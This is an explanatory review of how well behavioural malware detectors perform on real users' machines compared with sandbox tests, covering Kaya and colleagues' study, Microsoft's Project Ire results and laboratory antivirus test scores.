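The recordings cover about 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs from computers in more than 100 countries. The vendor's earlier defences could not determine whether these programs were harmful, so users ran them while the vendor's software recorded their behaviour. The malicious ones went undetected and infected real machines. Kaya and colleagues identified them from VirusTotal verdicts fetched in 2022, counting a program as malware if more than five engines flagged it. Because they waited four years, they could count malware that the vendor had missed.

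For comparison, they collected sandbox recordings of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from 2018 or earlier. The recordings came from two sandboxes, one belonging to the Chinese company Tencent and the other to VirusTotal. Programs that first appeared before 1 April 2018 went into the training sets and later ones into the test sets.

They tried three published types of detector. The simplest counts pairs of neighbouring items in a recording, such as a folder name followed by a file name. The other two are neural networks that read the recording like a text. All three did about equally well in the sandbox, but the simplest did best on users' computers. These are its results at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%:

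| Training recordings | Test recordings | Malware detected | After the researchers' improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% | – |
| Sandbox | Users' computers | 17% | 22% |
| Users' computers | Users' computers | 49% | 52% |

The test set from users' computers has about 400 malicious and 8,100 benign programs. A detector that catches 17% of the malware at an FPR of 1% therefore flags about 68 malicious programs and raises 81 false alarms, so most of its alarms are wrong. The detector trained on data from users' computers catches 196 malicious programs with the same 81 false alarms, a precision of 71%, but it still misses 204 malicious programs.

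These counts include each program once, using a random recording from its first day, but an installed detector would have to judge every run. In the test period, the malicious programs ran about 9,700 times and the benign ones 412,500 times. If the detection and false-alarm rates were the same for every run, the sandbox-trained detector would raise about 1,650 correct alarms and 4,100 false ones.

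### The files that earlier stages leave over

In a product, a behavioural detector judges only the files that earlier stages leave over. Kaya and colleagues measured how much this matters by changing the mix of malware in the sandbox test. They resampled it so that each family had the same share as on users' computers, and left the detector, the sandbox and the harmless programs as they were. Detection fell from 93% to 63%. (The version of the detector that did best on users' computers started slightly below 95%.)

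Part of this drop comes from generic malware, which engines flag without assigning it to a known family. It made up 4.8% of the malware in the original sandbox test and 23.8% on users' computers, and the detector caught only 38% of it. The larger share alone would lower detection by about 11 points. The other 19 points come from a different mix of named families. Emotet, a family that was spreading widely in 2018, made up 7.6% of the malware on users' computers and 0.5% in the sandbox test. Sivis, an older family, made up 0.3% on users' computers and 4.3% in the sandbox test.

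The true effect of the earlier stages may be larger than 30 points, because resampling matches the families but not the files within each family. For example, the Emotet files that got past a vendor's signatures were probably harder to detect than the average Emotet file in a public collection.

The remaining benign programs were also difficult to classify. Microsoft was their most common publisher, with 7.8% of the benign test programs, and nearly all of its files were updates for its antivirus product, Defender. These updates change sensitive parts of the system, much as malware does. When they were the only benign programs in the test, the area under the ROC curve fell from 87.5% to 62.6%, not far above chance. This test set contained about 620 of them, compared with two in the sandbox test set. A detector that wrongly flagged 13% of the 620 would use up its whole allowance of 81 false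 alarms.

A vendor can partly correct for the difference by changing the mix of malware families in the training data. Kaya and colleagues first gave every family an equal share of the sandbox training set, which lowered detection on users' computers from 16.7% to 15.9%. They then copied the mix of families found on users' computers during the training period, which raised detection to 20.0%.

### Borderline samples and wrong labels

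Discarding borderline samples makes a test easier, and Kaya and colleagues measured by how much. They counted a program as borderline if at least one engine but fewer than 20 flagged it. By that definition, 15.9% of the sandbox test set was borderline, compared with 27.7% of the programs from users' computers. Discarding them raised measured detection in every setting:

| Training and test recordings | All samples | Without borderline samples |
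|---|---|---|
| Both from the sandbox | 93.2% | 96.7% |
| Sandbox, then users' computers | 16.7% | 22.6% |
| Both from users' computers | 49.5% | 66.9% |

The detector was the same in both columns. Malware that few engines recognise tends to be hard for a new detector too, so removing it from the test removes many of the misses. Suppose a detector catches 56 of 70 well-known malicious programs and six of 30 borderline ones. Its detection rate is 62%, but a tester who drops the borderline programs will report 80%. The tester also drops harmless programs that look suspicious, which allows a lower decision threshold at the same FPR and raises the detection rate further.

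Some of the 17-point rise in the last row may be justified, though. If some borderline programs were mislabeled in the test, correct verdicts on them counted as errors, and removing those programs made the measurement more accurate. The experiment can't distinguish mislabeled programs from correctly labeled ones that are hard to classify.

Wrong labels also harm training. Six of the 19 programs from the game company Roblox in the training set were labeled as malware because more than five engines had flagged them. None of the 29 later Roblox programs in the test set were labeled as malware, but the trained detector gave them an average malware score of 40%, far above the average for harmless programs.

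To reduce this problem, Kaya and colleagues replaced the yes/no training labels with a number between 0 and 1:

label = min((d/20)^0.75, 1)

where d is the number of engines that flag the program. A program with six detections then gets a label of 0.41 instead of 1, so the detector is under less pressure to treat it as certain malware. This raised detection by one point for the simplest detector and by nearly six for one of the neural networks, from 43.5% to 49.2%. The network has more capacity to memorise individual wrong labels, which probably explains its larger gain.

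### Behaviour that changes between machines

The same program often does different things on different computers. Kaya and colleagues compared recordings of program behavior using a distance that is near 0 for almost identical recordings and near 1 for unrelated ones. For programs from the browser maker Opera, the average distance between two runs was 0.05 in Tencent's sandbox and 0.69 on users' computers. For the ransomware WannaCry, the figures were 0.16 and 0.44.

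Roblox's launcher downloaded a long list of game files on some real computers and started a game on others. One sandbox recorded a download, and the other recorded only a log file, probably because the program had no internet access. The launcher did not start a game in either sandbox, so a detector trained on their recordings had no example of that normal behaviour.

Because of this variation, a detector can flag a malicious program on one computer and miss it on another if the program's score is near the decision threshold. Even for a detector trained on data from users' computers, scores for the same malicious program had an average standard deviation of about ten percentage points across computers. Training on four recordings of each program instead of one raised the share of malware caught from 43.0% to 49.5%, but sixteen recordings raised it only to 49.9%.

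Sandbox recordings also contain false clues. Tencent's sandbox had a Chinese web browser installed, and some malware attached its code to the browser, as it would to any program it found. The browser appeared in the recordings of 9% of the training programs from that sandbox, all of them malicious, so a detector could learn to treat any contact with it as a sign of malware. On users' computers, the browser appeared with only 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. VirusTotal's sandbox had similar clues involving Spotify and the programming language Python. The researchers found more than 100 such clues in all. A detector trained in Tencent's sandbox caught at best 70% of the malware in VirusTotal's.

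Recording length also caused detection errors. Malware that detects a sandbox often stops at once, so very short recordings were usually malicious in the sandbox but not on users' computers. In the sandbox, the detector caught 89.8% of malware from families that seemed to avoid sandboxes and 83.0% from other families. On users' computers, it caught 20.4% (about 10 of 49 programs) and 23.3% (about 28 of 120). These counts are too small for the difference between the two rates to mean much by itself.

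Kaya and colleagues tried two remedies for these differences. One was to train the detector to treat two recordings of the same program alike, in the hope that it would ignore whatever is peculiar to one machine. This raised detection by one to two points.

The other lets the detector reject recordings that look unlike its training data instead of classifying them. At a setting that rejected 15% of sandbox recordings, it rejected 68% of the malware recordings from users' computers and 46% of the benign ones. The detection rate among accepted recordings rose to 25.6%, but with rejected malware counted as missed, the detector caught about 8% of all the malware, half as much as before. A company would need some other way to judge the rejected programs.

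### How firm the figures are

The 17% and 49% are somewhat too high because Kaya and colleagues used the test data to choose their models. For each setting they trained many versions of a detector, picked the 20 that did best on the test set and averaged their results. They did this because they had too little malware for a separate validation set. When they chose the versions by sandbox results instead, the sandbox-trained detector caught 11% to 14% of the malware on users' computers, and the one trained on users' computers caught 43%. With a validation set, the second detector would probably have caught between 43% and 49%.

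The percentages are also uncertain because there were only 400 malicious programs. The margin of error from chance alone is about four percentage points either side of 17% and five either side of 49%. The improvement from 49% to 52% amounts to about ten programs.

The labels are less certain than Kaya and colleagues suggest. They write that label noise had little effect because old and new labels agreed for 97% of the 17,000 training programs from users' computers. But the other 3% is about 500 programs, and only about 500 of the 17,000 were malware. They found labels from before April 2018 for only 24% of the programs. Even if they compared only these, about 120 labels had changed, which is a lot next to 500 malicious programs. The other 76% presumably got later labels, so the 49% may also benefit from information that nobody had at the time.

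Kaya and colleagues think that more training data is unlikely to close the gap with the sandbox results, although their training set was small and a vendor with more data could do better. In a separate experiment, the detector caught 35% of malware when it trained on a quarter of the data from users' computers, 41% on half and 46% on all of it, so each doubling added five or six points. If that trend continued, a vendor with ten times as much data would reach about 64%, and reaching 95% would require roughly 250,000 malicious programs that had slipped past earlier defences.

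The difference between 63% (the sandbox test with a realistic mix of malware) and 49% could also be partly due to the amount of training data. The researchers attribute it to varying behaviour, but the first detector had trained on 46,400 malicious programs and the second on about 500.

The recordings all come from one vendor's customers, are now eight years old, and leave out network activity. The detectors used each recording in full, so they classified malware only after it had finished running. A product that has to stop ransomware before it encrypts a user's files would have less data to use.

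### Project Ire on prepared and unresolved files

The two tests of Microsoft's Project Ire agent, on public Windows drivers and on nearly 4,000 unresolved files awaiting expert review, are newer evidence of the same effect. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, published in August 2025, also gives the false positive rates, which make it possible to calculate how common malware was in each test:

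| | Public drivers | Unresolved files |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malware detected (recall) | 83% | 26% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 4% |
| Precision | 98% | 89% |
| Malware in the test, calculated | about 54% | about 55% |

The last row follows from the other three by the precision formula. Since malware was about equally common in both tests, the class ratio can't explain why precision fell.

The unresolved files were harder to classify, but the driver test was also unusually favourable. Its malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use, and its harmless ones from Windows Update, so the agent might have told them apart by source rather than behaviour. The agent's language models may also have been trained on text about some of the listed drivers. Microsoft avoided that problem in the second test by using files created after the models' training ended.

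The calculated share implies about 2,200 malicious files among the unresolved ones. The agent would have caught 570 of them, missed 1,630 and raised about 70 false alarms. Its alarms were useful to the experts because nine in ten were right, but almost half of the files it didn't flag were malicious, which made a clean verdict nearly worthless. Help Net Security, reporting on Microsoft's announcement, wrote that the prototype "correctly flagged nearly 9 out of 10 malicious files". The figure is the precision, though the wording suggests a detection rate.

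If only 4.7% of the files were malicious, as in the test by Kaya and colleagues, the same rates would give a precision of 24%.

Microsoft has published little about the agent's performance since then. The agent's project page repeats the driver results and says that it will become part of Defender under the name Binary Analyzer. *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a case from June 2026 in which the agent correctly identified one file as malicious. It also didn't claim that the file intercepted network traffic, even though some names in the code suggested this. One case isn't enough to estimate how often the agent fails. Language models have become much better at reverse engineering since August 2025, so repeating the test on unresolved files would probably give a recall above 26%.

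### Malware that never leaves the collections

Public collections also contain a lot of malware that rarely appears on users' computers. McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, examined 405 malicious samples with some connection to AI, from programs that imitate an AI brand to ones that use a language model while they run. The study comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 samples (3%) had appeared on computers protected by the company's endpoint product, and the rest had appeared only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal. Most of the collection consisted of demonstrations, security tests and researchers' submissions.

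A detector could miss all 12 samples that reached customers and still score 97% on this collection. A test on the whole collection would mostly measure how well the detector recognises other researchers' experiments.

The count comes from a vendor with products to sell, and McBroom also writes that those products blocked every sample that reached a customer. The company can see only its own customers' computers, so some of the other 393 samples may have reached someone else's. The study also covers one unusual kind of malware that researchers have a particular reason to build and upload, so the 3% shouldn't be applied to malware in general. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) draws a broader conclusion from the same count, but showing that AI doesn't make malware more successful would also require knowing what share of ordinary samples reach customers.

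Kaya and colleagues also searched public sources for the original files of the programs that users had run. They found fewer than 10%, and most of those were malware. A researcher who relied on public collections would therefore have missed nearly all the harmless programs that the vendor's earlier defences couldn't classify, which are the ones that cause a late-stage detector's false alarms.

### Why product tests report over 99%

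Independent laboratories regularly test the products that people install, and their results look much better. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) ran 20 consumer products against 10,000 malicious files in March 2026. The laboratory first had each product scan the files with and without an internet connection. It then ran every file that the scans had missed, and counted a failure if the product neither prevented nor reversed all the changes the file made. These are some of the results:

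| | Found by scan, offline | Found by scan, online | Stopped in the end | Of files missed by online scan, share stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 products | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 93% | 14 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 96% | 3 |
| Malwarebytes | 92.4% | 98.3% | 99.59% | 76% | 23 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 86% | 8 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 93% | 54 |

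The fifth column is calculated from the two before it and is approximate because an offline scan can occasionally find a file that an online scan misses.

A product can do this well even if its last stage is weak. If the earlier stages catch a share s of the malware and the last stage catches a share b of what is left, the product as a whole catches

1 − (1 − s)(1 − b)

Kaya and colleagues give an example in which static stages catch 95% of malware and a behavioural stage catches 80% of the rest, for a total of 99%. If the behavioural stage caught only 49% of the rest, the total would be 97.5%, and at 17% it would be 95.9%. The behavioural stage's rate has to be measured on files that the earlier stages missed. Using the 95% rate from a sandbox test instead would give a total of 99.75%.

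Small differences between these totals mean large differences in the number of infections. On average, the products' online scans missed 320 of the 10,000 files, and 21 of those got through the last stage. With a last stage that caught 49% of the missed files, about 163 would have got through, nearly eight times as many, and the product would still have scored 98.4%.

By the same arithmetic, an FPR of 1% is more tolerable at a late stage than for a whole product. Suppose a million harmless programs arrive and the earlier stages clear 99% of them. The last stage checks the remaining 10,000 and wrongly flags 100, which is 0.01% of the total.

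Weak late stages can't be the whole explanation, however, because the products in this test stopped 93% of the files their online scans had missed, far more than the 49% on users' computers. A commercial product can use its vendor's cloud service and other information besides a recording of behaviour, and AV-Comparatives also gives it credit for undoing damage afterwards. The malware was also different. AV-Comparatives used telemetry to choose recent, widespread files and stopped collecting them at the start of February, which gave vendors at least four weeks before the test to examine the files or their relatives. Kaya and colleagues used only programs that a vendor's product had failed to stop when they first appeared. If the vendor's behavioural stage had caught other malware that is missing from the data, the programs in their test were harder to detect than the malware that usually reaches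 that stage.

A laboratory's samples can't include malware that nobody has recognised yet, and choosing widespread files also leaves out malware made for a single victim. EMBER2024's challenge set comes closer to these cases because it consists of files that no engine flagged at first.

In some ways the test is stricter than its scores suggest, because AV-Comparatives groups similar variants so that one family can't dominate, and removes some of the older files that every product detects. But the 20 products use only about 13 different detection engines. G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE use Bitdefender's engine, three others use Avira's, and AVG and Norton use Avast's.

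The false alarms are harder to interpret because AV-Comparatives' main results give the number each product raised but not the size of the clean set, so the counts can't be turned into FPRs. The appendix, *False Alarm Test* (2026), warns that a product can easily get a high malware score by accepting more false alarms. It counts several false alarms on one application as one, and doesn't count alarms on "highly questionable tools" such as programs that generate licence keys. Leaving these tools out is reasonable for a consumer guide, but they are the kind of borderline goodware that is hard for detectors to classify.

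Other tests address the month's delay. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) exposed 20 products to threats from the internet and checked whether each threat could alter the system. The malware comes from web addresses that are live during the test, so vendors have less time to prepare. A product can also succeed by blocking the address without recognising the file. AV-TEST, a German laboratory, tested 30 home and business products on Windows 11 in July and August 2026, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Virenschutz unter Windows 11 für Privatanwender&Unternehmen (Juli/August 2026)* (2026).

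Kaya and colleagues recommend testing the whole chain of detectors on every program that reaches users' computers, with each stage checking only the programs that earlier stages passed on. That would show how many infections a better behavioural model prevents, and whether clearing more files early prevents false alarms or lets more malware through. They couldn't run this test themselves because they had only behaviour recordings for most of the programs, and static detectors need the original files. A security vendor has both the files and the recordings, and could run the test without publishing its customers' data. The researchers offer something similar on a small scale. Anyone can send them a trained behavioural detector, and they will run it on the recordings from users' computers and return the results.
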